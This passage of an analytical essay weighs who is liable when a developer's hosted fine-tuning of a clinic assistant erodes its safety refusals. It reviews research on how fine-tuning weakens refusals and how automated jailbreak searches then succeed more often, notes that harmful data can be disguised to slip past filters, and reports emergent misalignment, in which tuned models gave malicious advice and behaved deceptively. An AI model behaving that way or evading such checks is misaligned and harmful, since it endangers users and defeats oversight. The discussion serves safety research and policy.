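If no reasonable test would have exposed the safety degradation, the claim that the developer was careless is much weaker. Weil argues in a 2026 manuscript that negligence law cannot cover failures of this kind, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find the decision to release a model careless in itself if the remaining danger was too great. By his reasoning, a developer might be negligent for selling fine-tuning for assistants that advise patients if it could not make fine-tuning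 safe enough for that purpose.

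## The view that both should answer, according to control

A third view is that the developer and the clinics should both answer for the patient's injury, each for what it controlled. The clinics controlled the messages and the assistant's use, and the developer controlled the safety training and the fine-tuning run. Several scholars have tried to turn this idea into rules, but they disagree about how much of the liability each company should bear.

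### Dividing the work between the two companies

The most detailed proposal is *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), by Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford. They treat every answer from a customized model as the joint product of two companies. They rank the ways of customizing a model from light to heavy, starting with written instructions and ending with fine-tuning and then distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They argue that a company's duties should grow with the extent of its changes and with the likelihood and severity of harm.

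They start from the view that developers should generally not be liable for risks that come solely from how a customer uses the model. If the base model behaves well in standard tests, they think it reasonable to blame the customization. They make an exception for developers that fail to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations. That exception could decide the clinic case, because developers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A base model can also pass every standard test and still lose its refusals in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

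Hacker and Holweg would split the testing too. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, while the customer would test the tuned model under the conditions in which people will use it. The clinics, for instance, would ask it about doses. But neither company would then test the tuned model with the standard list of harmful requests, which most researchers have used to detect safety loss. Hacker and Holweg also call for joint testing of base and tuned models, which could close this gap if the developer repeated its own safety tests on each tuned model.

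To decide what needs testing, they use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Engineers commonly score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If an assistant names a dangerous dose, that failure might score 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 216. Misspelling a doctor's name might score 1, 5 and 2, which gives 10. The clinics could do this in an afternoon, but they would probably leave weakened refusals off the list unless someone had told them about the problem.

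Reading the data might not have helped them complete the list. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same organization. Every report could be accurate, and someone who read them all might not expect the model to accuse the wrong person.

The law also has to separate minor changes from those large enough to give a customer the duties of a model's maker. Hacker and Holweg would combine a threshold for the amount of computation used in training with "consequence scanning", a review of whether the change creates new risks or increases existing ones. A customer whose change counted as substantial would also become a manufacturer under European product liability law.

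Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning affects safety. For a given model, it grows roughly with the amount of text processed in training. The clinics' 5,000 messages and replies might come to 1.5 million tokens, or word fragments, and the training might pass over them three times. If the base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the clinics' run would have used about one 440,000th of the original compute. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Any compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss such changes, so the review of consequences would have to catch them.

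Hacker and Holweg want the makers of general models to bear some duties as well as customers. They argue that this is efficient because one company can act at the source and spare a thousand others the work. They also propose a database of models and their modifications, and simpler compliance procedures for small businesses, which would remain fully liable. The clinics would have less paperwork but could still owe the patient $1 million.

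### Liability for changing what a model can do

Current liability rules treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, according to Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*. Leyi Zhang argues that this separates legal responsibility from actual control, because fine-tuning changes what a model will do, how risky it is and which purposes it suits. Zhang calls the change "capability reconfiguration" and would build liability for it from five elements:

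- Liability follows the capability to control the model.
- The duty of care lasts through the whole fine-tuning process and adapts as circumstances change.
- Responsibility for data has its own liability rules.
- An objective test determines whether a company should have foreseen that the model's capabilities would expand.
- Companies must disclose risks and keep records.

Under an objective test, liability normally depends on what a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen. Neither the developer nor the clinics could defend themselves by showing that none of their staff had considered the danger. This standard is demanding for a company that buys fine-tuning once, and much would depend on whether a court compared the clinics with other clinics or with businesses that build software.

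The test is also a poor fit for this injury if "capabilities" means knowledge or skills, since the base model probably already contained the dose information. But Zhang's account of fine-tuning also covers changes in a model's behavioral boundaries, such as a lost refusal.

Record-keeping is the element that best suits private data. The clinics could keep the messages, and the developer could keep the training settings, the test results and both versions of the model. If the patient sued, a court-appointed expert could examine everything without the developer's staff opening the messages. The developer would have to keep its copies after retiring the model, though, because developers often retire hosted models within a few years and a patient may sue later than that.

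Zhang sees European law moving toward this approach through its rules on substantial modification. According to Zhang, China's rules on generative AI provide general principles but no specific way to assign responsibility for fine-tuning.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

Liability usually matters only after an injury, but a regulator can impose duties in advance, and a company that breaks them may find it harder to defend a negligence claim. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares options for regulating downstream developers in Europe and the United Kingdom. These are companies that modify someone else's model, which would include the clinics.

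A government could regulate these companies directly, for example by making them test the tuned model for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. Williams and colleagues worry that the companies are too numerous and varied for a single set of rules to work. The companies may also know too little about the base model to find the risks they have created, let alone fix them. The clinics fit this description well.

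The alternative is to make the original developer reduce the risks of later changes by building in safeguards or limiting how customers may modify the model. Developers are fewer than customers and usually have more money and expertise. But they cannot predict every modification, and they might protect themselves by forbidding useful ones. If a developer's safeguards failed, the regulator might have no direct power over the customer.

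Governments could instead pass no new rules for customers, and either clarify how existing tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) applies to them or publish voluntary guidance. This would burden companies least, but Williams and colleagues doubt it would be enough. They recommend guidance for both developers and customers, and they expect developers will also need binding duties to limit the risks of later modifications. Customers should face binding duties only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

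On this view, both sides are responsible, but the developer more so. The clinics would probably receive only guidance, since a single wrong dose is far less serious than the cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the paper's main concerns. This division seems sensible for hosted fine-tuning, where the developer is already involved in every training run. It would work less well for released weights, because the developer must add its safeguards before it knows who will train the model or why.

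### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A rule for one company can also change how the other behaves. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on July 20, 2026, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They find that a weak safety requirement placed only on customers can leave the product less safe than no requirement would.

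Laufer illustrates the idea with restaurants in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but asked nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. He objects to searching for the one company best placed to prevent harm, because that ignores how the others will respond. His objection directly challenges Calabresi's test, which looks for that company.

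The game has two players, a developer *G* (the "generalist") and a customer *D* (the "domain specialist"). A regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The developer then either builds a model with a certain level of performance and safety or drops out. The customer sees the result and either improves it further or drops out. The two share the revenue if both stay in, and get nothing if either drops out.

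The 2026 paper covers both performance and safety, but the mechanism is easier to follow with safety alone, as in a March 2025 draft by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Let β₀ be the safety of the developer's model and β₁ the safety of the finished product. The two companies earn

$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

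Here *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. The customer moves last. Adding an amount *x* of safety earns the customer *x*/2 in revenue and costs it *x*², so it does best by adding 0.25, whatever the developer did before. The developer has the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

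Now suppose the regulator requires the customer to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The product is already at 0.50, but the developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the customer to reach 0.40 alone. The customer's share of the revenue is 0.20 and its costs are 0.16, so it still earns 0.04 and stays in business. The developer earns 0.20 without spending anything, which is more than before. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

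Without the rule, this would not have paid. The customer would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. The same arithmetic gives the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Customer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the customer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
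| 1.00 for the customer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the customer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the customer alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the customer from dropping out and takes all the profit. With suitable minimums for both, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They could not have achieved this by agreement without a rule to make the customer's promise credible, because the customer would have earned more by breaking it once the developer had done its part, and the developer would have expected that.

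### What drives the result

In the example, a minimum for the customer backfires only when it is weak, between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range the developer does better by carrying on as before, and above it the product has to become safer than it was. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the range can be narrow, but they prove that one exists whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. The effect persisted in simulations that let the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires in the model.

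The model also assumes that buyers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, an unregulated product would have a safety level of zero and no rule could lower it. The clinics may be close to this situation, because patients can see how quickly the assistant replies but not which questions it would refuse. Competition between developers could also weaken the effect, since customers could avoid one that cut back on safety.

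A more serious limitation for private fine-tuning is that the model assumes the customer can only add safety or leave it unchanged, whereas in the clinic case the customer's data removed it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a June 2025 draft by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, acknowledges in a footnote that fine-tuning can degrade safety and leaves the problem to later work.

Suppose, in the same example, that fine-tuning destroys half of the safety the developer built in, and both companies know it. The developer then contributes only 0.125, half of which is lost, and the customer still adds 0.25. Without any rule, the product ends up at about 0.31, which is less safe than before. A minimum for the customer now backfires only between about 0.28 and 0.31, and it does less damage, because the developer has less effort to withdraw.

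Even this extension does not account for the unseen data. In the game, both companies know how safe the model is at every stage, and the regulator can measure the finished product. But a legal minimum is of little use if neither company knows that the product has fallen below it, as may have happened with the clinics. They did not know that their assistant had stopped refusing a kind of request it used to refuse, and the developer may not have known either, in which case neither could have decided to make up for it.

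The game also leaves out injured patients and courts, and Laufer and colleagues warn against using it to choose between taxes and product liability. It is most relevant to negligence, which works somewhat like a minimum standard because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts required only the clinics to take care, and set a low standard, developers would have less reason to make refusals that survive fine-tuning. This is a reason for caution about the first view, although the game does not measure how developers behave.

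### When each company relies on the other

Sharing responsibility can also make each party less careful. Suppose the developer and the clinics each run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. If the tests fail independently, together they catch 96%. But if each party relaxes because the other is also checking, and each test then catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is less than the 80% one careful party would catch alone.

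The usual answer is to give each company specific tasks and make it liable for neglecting them, whatever the other did. For example, the developer might have to repeat its safety tests on the tuned model, and the clinics might have to test it with realistic questions about medicines. Some of these tests would overlap, which is useful when a single harmful answer that one test misses can injure someone.

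Dividing responsibility also creates problems for the patient. Zhang lists "liability fragmentation" among the characteristic risks of fine-tuning, and here it could mean two companies blaming each other while she waits for compensation. If each company owes only its own share and the clinics are bankrupt, she loses their part. Joint and several liability would prevent that, but it would make the developer guarantee its customers' debts, much as under the second view.

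Indemnities can also undo the division, because they might require the clinics to repay the developer's share. The court's apportionment would then give the developer little reason to be more cautious. A law that divides responsibility by control would therefore need to limit these indemnities, at least where a large developer writes the terms and a small customer has to accept them.

### What counts as control

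In private fine-tuning, the customer holds the data and the developer runs the training. The clinics could truthfully say that they never touched the model, and the developer could truthfully say that it never saw the data. The damage depends on both the data and the training settings, and when a model stops refusing a request it used to refuse, no formula can determine what percentage of the change came from each.

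Courts do not need such a formula if they ask who could have taken a particular precaution. Only the developer could have changed the original safety training, but either company could have tested the tuned model with questions before launch or kept it away from patients.

Each company's share of liability depends on how the model is deployed. If the same model ran on Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon would become a third company with some control, and the developer would have far less. A developer that had released the weights could have acted only before the release. This flexibility is an advantage over the first two views, but it makes lawsuits harder to predict and more expensive.

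Employment law has dealt with a similar problem. Laufer and colleagues describe fatal crashes involving delivery firms that worked for Amazon under its strict rules. Amazon denied liability because the drivers worked for contractors. Labor regulators have answered such arguments with "joint employment", under which the companies that shape working conditions share the duties to workers. A developer that sets the training method and price of fine-tuning but disclaims the result is in a comparable position, although the clinics have far more freedom than a delivery contractor.

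Companies may also give up control to avoid liability. Laufer and colleagues cite two American cases from the 1990s about harmful posts on online services. A court found Prodigy liable because it moderated users' posts, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not liable. Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from much liability for users' posts, partly because it worried that this difference would discourage moderation. Liability based on control could likewise give developers a reason not to test tuned models.

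One reply, suggested by Zhang's phrase "control-capability", is to ask what a company could have controlled, whether or not it did. The developer in the clinic case could have tested the model, so it would gain nothing by choosing not to. This reply works less well against a developer that moves its models to a service it cannot access. Such a move may protect patients' privacy, and a court would struggle to tell whether the developer made it for that reason or to avoid liability.

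The developer may also have had more control over the data than its promise suggests. Software could scan the clinics' messages and return a single risk score without any employee reading them. If such a score reliably predicted which files weaken refusals, the developer could have foreseen the danger in this file without breaking its promise.

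## Can toxicity and similarity scores flag risky data?

Toxicity and similarity are the simplest scores that software could compute for a customer's file without anyone reading it. Toxicity scores pick out openly harmful data, but so far neither score has reliably identified the harmless-looking data that weakens a model's refusals.

### How a toxicity classifier scores a file

A toxicity classifier is a small language model trained on texts that people labeled as abusive or acceptable. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used a classifier designed to detect abuse aimed at people's ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5, the tool's default threshold.

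To score a whole file, software scores each example and reports either the average or the share above a threshold. The average can hide a few toxic messages. Suppose 4,990 of the clinics' 5,000 messages score 0.001 and ten toxic ones score 0.95. The average is only about 0.003, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch all ten.

Dangerous text can get a low toxicity score. A polite and accurate recipe for a nerve agent contains no abuse, so a classifier trained on hate speech may pass it. Broader moderation tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, also detect dangerous content, but they still classify a text by its content alone. The sentence "take two tablets twice a day" is good advice from a nurse who has read the patient's record but dangerous from an assistant when nobody has checked the record, and no score for the sentence can capture that difference.

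Fine-tuning on data with little toxicity can still make a model more toxic. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, one of the everyday instruction sets from the 2023 experiments, which contains no deliberately toxic material. They gave the models 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abusive answers. The share of toxic answers rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models, and in Google's Gemma-2B it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%.

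### Measuring similarity

To compare two texts, software turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning inside a model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, here *u* and *v*:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the score for (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, though vectors used in practice have hundreds or thousands of entries.

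A similarity score means little unless the reader knows which texts were compared. Researchers have compared fine-tuning data with known harmful examples and with the developer's own safety-training data, and have compared each prompt in a dataset with its own response. These comparisons test different ideas, so a good result for one is not evidence that another works.

### Similarity to known harmful examples

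Data that looks harmless to a reader may still lie close to harmful data inside the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, built a filter on this idea. They took 100 harmful requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They then recorded the model's internal state for every pair, at the layer where small changes affect refusals most, and averaged the harmful pairs and the refusals separately. A training example with internal state *r* gets the score

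$$\text{score} = S(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - S(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

so it ranks high if it lies nearer to the harmful answers than to the refusals.

The ranking helps identify risky data. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca, the model's attack success rate rose from 3.5% to 39%. It rose to 18.5% with 1,000 random examples and fell to zero with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The high-scoring examples tended to have long answers set out point by point, a format that many businesses use for good reasons.

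Scores can pick out the extremes of a dataset more easily than they can protect a customer's model. Li and colleagues also took 10,000 examples of medical question answering, removed the 2,000 that scored highest, and trained on the rest. Llama 3.1 then gave answers of the most harmful grade to 10.25% of the test requests, compared with 11% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The percentages imply 400 requests, so the filter prevented about three more of these answers than random removal did. The filter helped more on Qwen2.5, where the rate was 20.5%, compared with 25.75% after random removal. Two rival filters, which rank examples by their effect on training, did worse on Llama 3.1 than random removal, at 18% and 20.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent safety loss and that their scores depend on the choice of reference examples.

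Closeness to harmful data may not be the best guide to risk. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples. Fine-tuning a Llama-2 model on 100 random examples from a group of list-style questions did 15.7% more damage to its safety than fine-tuning it on the 100 examples closest to known harmful ones.

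The filter would also be hard for a developer to use in practice because it ranks examples within a single file, and even a safe file has a top 2,000. To decide which uploads need a closer look, the developer would need a score that is comparable across customers, such as a clinic and a hotel.

### Similarity to the safety training

Hsiung and colleagues focused mainly on the developer's side. They suspected that refusals are fragile when the safety training data resembles the customer's fine-tuning data, because both rounds of training then act on the same narrow region.

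Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so the team did its own safety training. It took a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and taught the model to follow instructions and handle dangerous requests, using examples from a pool of 7,774. For each customer task, the team selected the safety examples most similar to the task, the least similar, or a random set. It then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe.

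| Customer's data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

With 5,000 safety examples, the results fit the theory, but the gaps between the most and least similar sets are only 5 and 3.3 percentage points, or 15 and 10 answers out of the 300 test requests that the percentages imply. With 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worst on Alpaca, which the theory doesn't predict. In another test, with openly harmful customer data, the 5,000 least similar safety examples gave the worst result.

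The paper's headline figure is a gap of 10.33 points. A gap of that size appears in the Alpaca run with extra safety examples mixed in, and again in a larger model tuned on SAMSum. The larger model's comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the versions with the most similar safety data were already about six points less safe on average before fine-tuning on any customer's data.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the customer's task. With the full pool of safety data, 32.3% of answers were unsafe on Alpaca and 29.7% on SAMSum, both lower than with any of the selected sets. A developer that threw out safety data because it resembled a customer's task could therefore make the model less safe.

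The experiment also varied the safety data while holding the customer's data fixed. The similarity score helps a developer choose among its own models. Hsiung and colleagues suggest keeping several models with different safety training and giving each customer the one whose training data least resembles the customer's file. The experiment did not test whether the score can also sort dangerous uploads from safe ones.

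If this score became reliable, it would strengthen the case for holding developers liable, because they could compute it automatically for every upload. A clinic cannot compute it, because the developer keeps the safety data secret. Hsiung and colleagues recommend this secrecy so that attackers cannot imitate the data.

### Six datasets and three attacks

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked in *Accidental Vulnerability* for dataset features that correlate with safety loss. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets using rank-16 adapters, and stopped each run at the same training loss to make the models comparable. Four datasets were harmless: Alpaca, and smaller question-and-answer sets on electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, came from safety research and pair dangerous requests with compliant answers.

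The team then attacked each model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, three programs that search automatically for wording that defeats refusals. Each attack had five attempts at every request. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Training data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% | |
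| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% | 1.6 |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 1.2 |
| Legal | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 23.7 |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 42.9 |

For each dataset, Pandey and colleagues also calculated average toxicity, length, sentiment, reading difficulty and vocabulary variety. They measured the cosine similarity between each prompt and its response, a rough indication of how closely the response sticks to the prompt.

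They compared these features with attack success using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the datasets agree, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. The correlation was 0.71 for prompt toxicity, 0.70 for response toxicity and 0.04 for prompt-response similarity. Toxicity therefore looks like a useful warning sign and similarity looks useless, but the correlation for response length was also 0.71, so counting words would have worked as well as running the toxicity classifier.

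### What the correlation rests on

The paper reports a p-value of about 0.001 for prompt toxicity, meaning that if there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would arise about once in a thousand times. That figure fits a calculation with 18 data points, presumably six datasets times three attacks. But the three attacks on each model involve the same dataset and the same toxicity score. With six data points, one per dataset, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.12, which most researchers would not count as significant.

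Of the six datasets, the two with the highest toxicity scores also taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, which is enough to explain their large effect. Almost any feature that set these two apart from the other four would have correlated strongly with the effect. Their prompts averaged only about 0.03 on the toxicity scale from 0 to 1, so a developer that looked at averages would need a very low threshold to notice them.

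A developer that screened by toxicity would have ranked two harmless datasets, Alpaca and the legal data, in the wrong order of risk. The legal prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.0007, compared with 0.0016 for Alpaca's, and the legal responses were also less toxic. Yet attack success rose by 2.9 points after training on the legal data and by 1.6 after training on Alpaca.

Still, these rises are too small to support a firm conclusion either way. The percentages imply 80 test requests, so each request is worth 1.25 points. Across the three attacks (240 results), the legal model complied seven more times than the base model, the Alpaca model four more and the engineering model three more. Under the GCG attack, three of the legal model's extra failures were on copyright requests, such as reproducing song lyrics. On 400 harmful requests made without any attack, the harmless datasets raised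 the success rate by at most 0.75 points, or three answers, while the harmful datasets raised it from 17% to 57% and 62%.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced safety far more in the 2023 experiments, perhaps because the models and training settings differed. If harmless data causes almost no safety loss in an experiment, the results cannot show which harmless data is risky.

Pandey and colleagues also offer a causal explanation. They propose that toxic data shifts the model's internal state more during training, and that this shift, which they call drift, makes attacks succeed. They test this with mediation analysis, which splits a feature's total effect into an indirect part that passes through drift and a direct part that does not. For prompt toxicity, they estimate a total effect of 0.88, of which 0.82 passes through drift. For response toxicity, they estimate a total effect of 0.94, of which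 only 0.10 passes through drift. They read the remaining 0.84 as a direct effect, but its p-value is 0.59, so it could easily be zero.

This analysis adds measurements from different stages of training, but like the correlation, it is weak because it covers only six datasets, each with one average toxicity score. Datasets with toxic prompts mostly had toxic responses as well, so it is hard to believe that toxic prompts and toxic responses work in such different ways.

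The drift figures are also puzzling. Early in training, the harmful datasets caused much more drift than Alpaca, but by step 500 Alpaca's drift was about 24 times theirs. The attack in this part of the study was strong enough to succeed against the base model 62.5% of the time. At step 500, it succeeded 70% of the time against both the cybersecurity and LAT-Harmful models.

A better test would change only the toxicity of one dataset, for example by rewording its abusive passages. Pandey and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether screening datasets in advance can predict which models become vulnerable.

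### Data that content scores miss

Some fine-tuning data changes a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model.

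A toxicity classifier can detect little in insecure code, where a typical flaw is a line that lets every user of a computer change a file. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Both the harmful and the teaching datasets contained insecure code, so scoring the code alone could not distinguish them.

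Other software might have flagged the insecure code, since programmers have tools that look for security flaws. Reddy and colleagues could also partly separate the insecure examples from secure ones by their gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's weights. The clinics' messages, however, contain no flaw for a specialist to find. Emergent misalignment is a more relevant warning for customers whose files record careless work, such as a clinic whose staff often gave bad advice.

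People who want to remove a model's safeguards can also disguise harmful data so that filters let it through.

There is little direct evidence that ordinary filters miss risky data that looks harmless, although researchers often say they do. Li and colleagues point out that Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool and MD-Judge are designed to flag clearly harmful content, but they did not run those filters on the examples their own method had identified. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless cite Li and colleagues as having shown that toxicity filters struggle with such data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also states that harmless examples can evade detection entirely. In a more direct but very small test in 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the ten "obedient agent" examples.

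The claim is probably still correct, because there is a plausible reason for it. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had a stronger tendency to comply with both. That fits Qi and colleagues' suggestion that training on helpful answers itself weakens refusals. Nearly every customer's file is full of helpful answers, including the clinics' file, which has 5,000.

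### China's pass rates for training data

China has written content checks into its national standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. Providers of AI services may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and they must filter all their training data before use. An assessor then checks the result in two ways:

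- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean.
- Software scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it scans must be clean.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a companion standard, applies the same checks and pass rates to fine-tuning data, which it expressly counts as training data. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to separatism, discrimination, defamation and, for services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate content. All 31 concern what a text contains rather than what training on it does to a model.

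The clinics' file would probably pass if the patients had consented to the use of their personal details, which the standards also protect. Most of the harmless data that has weakened refusals in experiments would probably pass too.

The pass rates are also fairly loose for openly harmful data. A hand check that allows 4% of messages to be harmful would pass a file of 5,000 containing 200 harmful messages. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only 100, though they did not mix them with harmless data.

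A stricter rule for fine-tuning data partly closes this gap. After filtering, a random sample of at least 10% of the data, or 1,000 items, must contain no known risk. If ten harmful messages remained among the 5,000, a sample of 500 would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 11% of the time.

The duties fall on the service provider, meaning anyone who offers generative AI to the public through a chat window or a programming interface. That could include the developer, and perhaps the clinics if their patients count as the public. The manual check requires someone to read at least 4,000 items, which would be awkward for a developer that has promised not to read the messages. The clinics could do the check themselves, but they would learn almost nothing about whether the assistant will name a dose.

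Other parts of the companion standard are more relevant because they concern the model itself. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, and the provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Providers must also have a process for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, but the standard does not specify whether fine-tuning for one customer counts as an important update.

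Both documents are recommended standards, not binding laws. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in a note to the English translation of the Basic Safety Requirements that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Screening 10,000 uploads

An imperfect score can still be useful, but its errors matter more than they may appear to. Suppose customers upload 10,000 files, 3% of which would cause serious safety loss, and an automatic screen catches 60% of the risky files but wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented and probably generous for a screen that measures only toxicity.

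| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes safety loss | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Does not | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged files are risky. Although 60% of risky files are flagged and only 5% of harmless ones, harmless files are so much more common that they make up most of the flags. The other 40% of risky files, 120 in total, pass unflagged.

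A more sensitive screen would miss fewer risky files but wrongly flag more of the others. If it caught 90% of the risky files and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, only 30 risky files would get through, but the developer would have to deal with 3,180 flags, of which fewer than one in eleven would be correct.

The result also depends heavily on how common risky files are. If they made up 20% of uploads instead of 3%, the original screen's flags would be right about 75% of the time. The true share is unknown, and it would vary with the base model, the training settings and how much safety loss counts as serious. So if a developer tells a court only that its screen wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, the court cannot judge how reliable a flag or a pass is.

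Refusing every flagged file would make little sense, since the developer would turn away 485 harmless customers to stop 180 risky ones. Testing the models trained on flagged files is more reasonable. At $200 each, as in the earlier example, 665 tests cost $133,000, compared with $2 million for testing all 10,000. The money is also well spent because a flagged file is nine times as likely as the average upload to cause safety loss.

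A flag would also change the developer's legal position. If the developer saw the warning and released the model untested, it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A pass would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because about one in 78 of the files that passed would still be risky. If the developer tested only the flagged models, it would release the other 120 untested. With a toxicity screen, those would probably include the clinics' assistant, because nothing in the clinics' messages would raise the score.

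## Do measures of an example's effect on the model work better?

A toxicity score depends on a text's wording. Researchers have also tried to estimate how training on a text would change the model, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. These estimates can identify examples that look harmless but weaken refusals, and removing such examples usually makes the tuned model safer. But the main studies rank examples within public datasets and do not test whether a score can identify a risky file from a customer like the clinics.

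### How a gradient can reveal a hidden risk

Suppose a training example asks for three dinner ideas and the answer begins with "1." Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to begin other answers with "1.", including its answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. That answer should begin with a refusal. Once the model has written "1." instead, it will probably list the steps.

An example's gradient captures this side effect, because it holds the change that training on the example would push for in each weight. When two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one also makes the model more likely to give the answer in the other. A model's loss on an example measures how improbable it finds the desired answer. After one small training step on example *z*, the loss on another example *z′* falls by roughly

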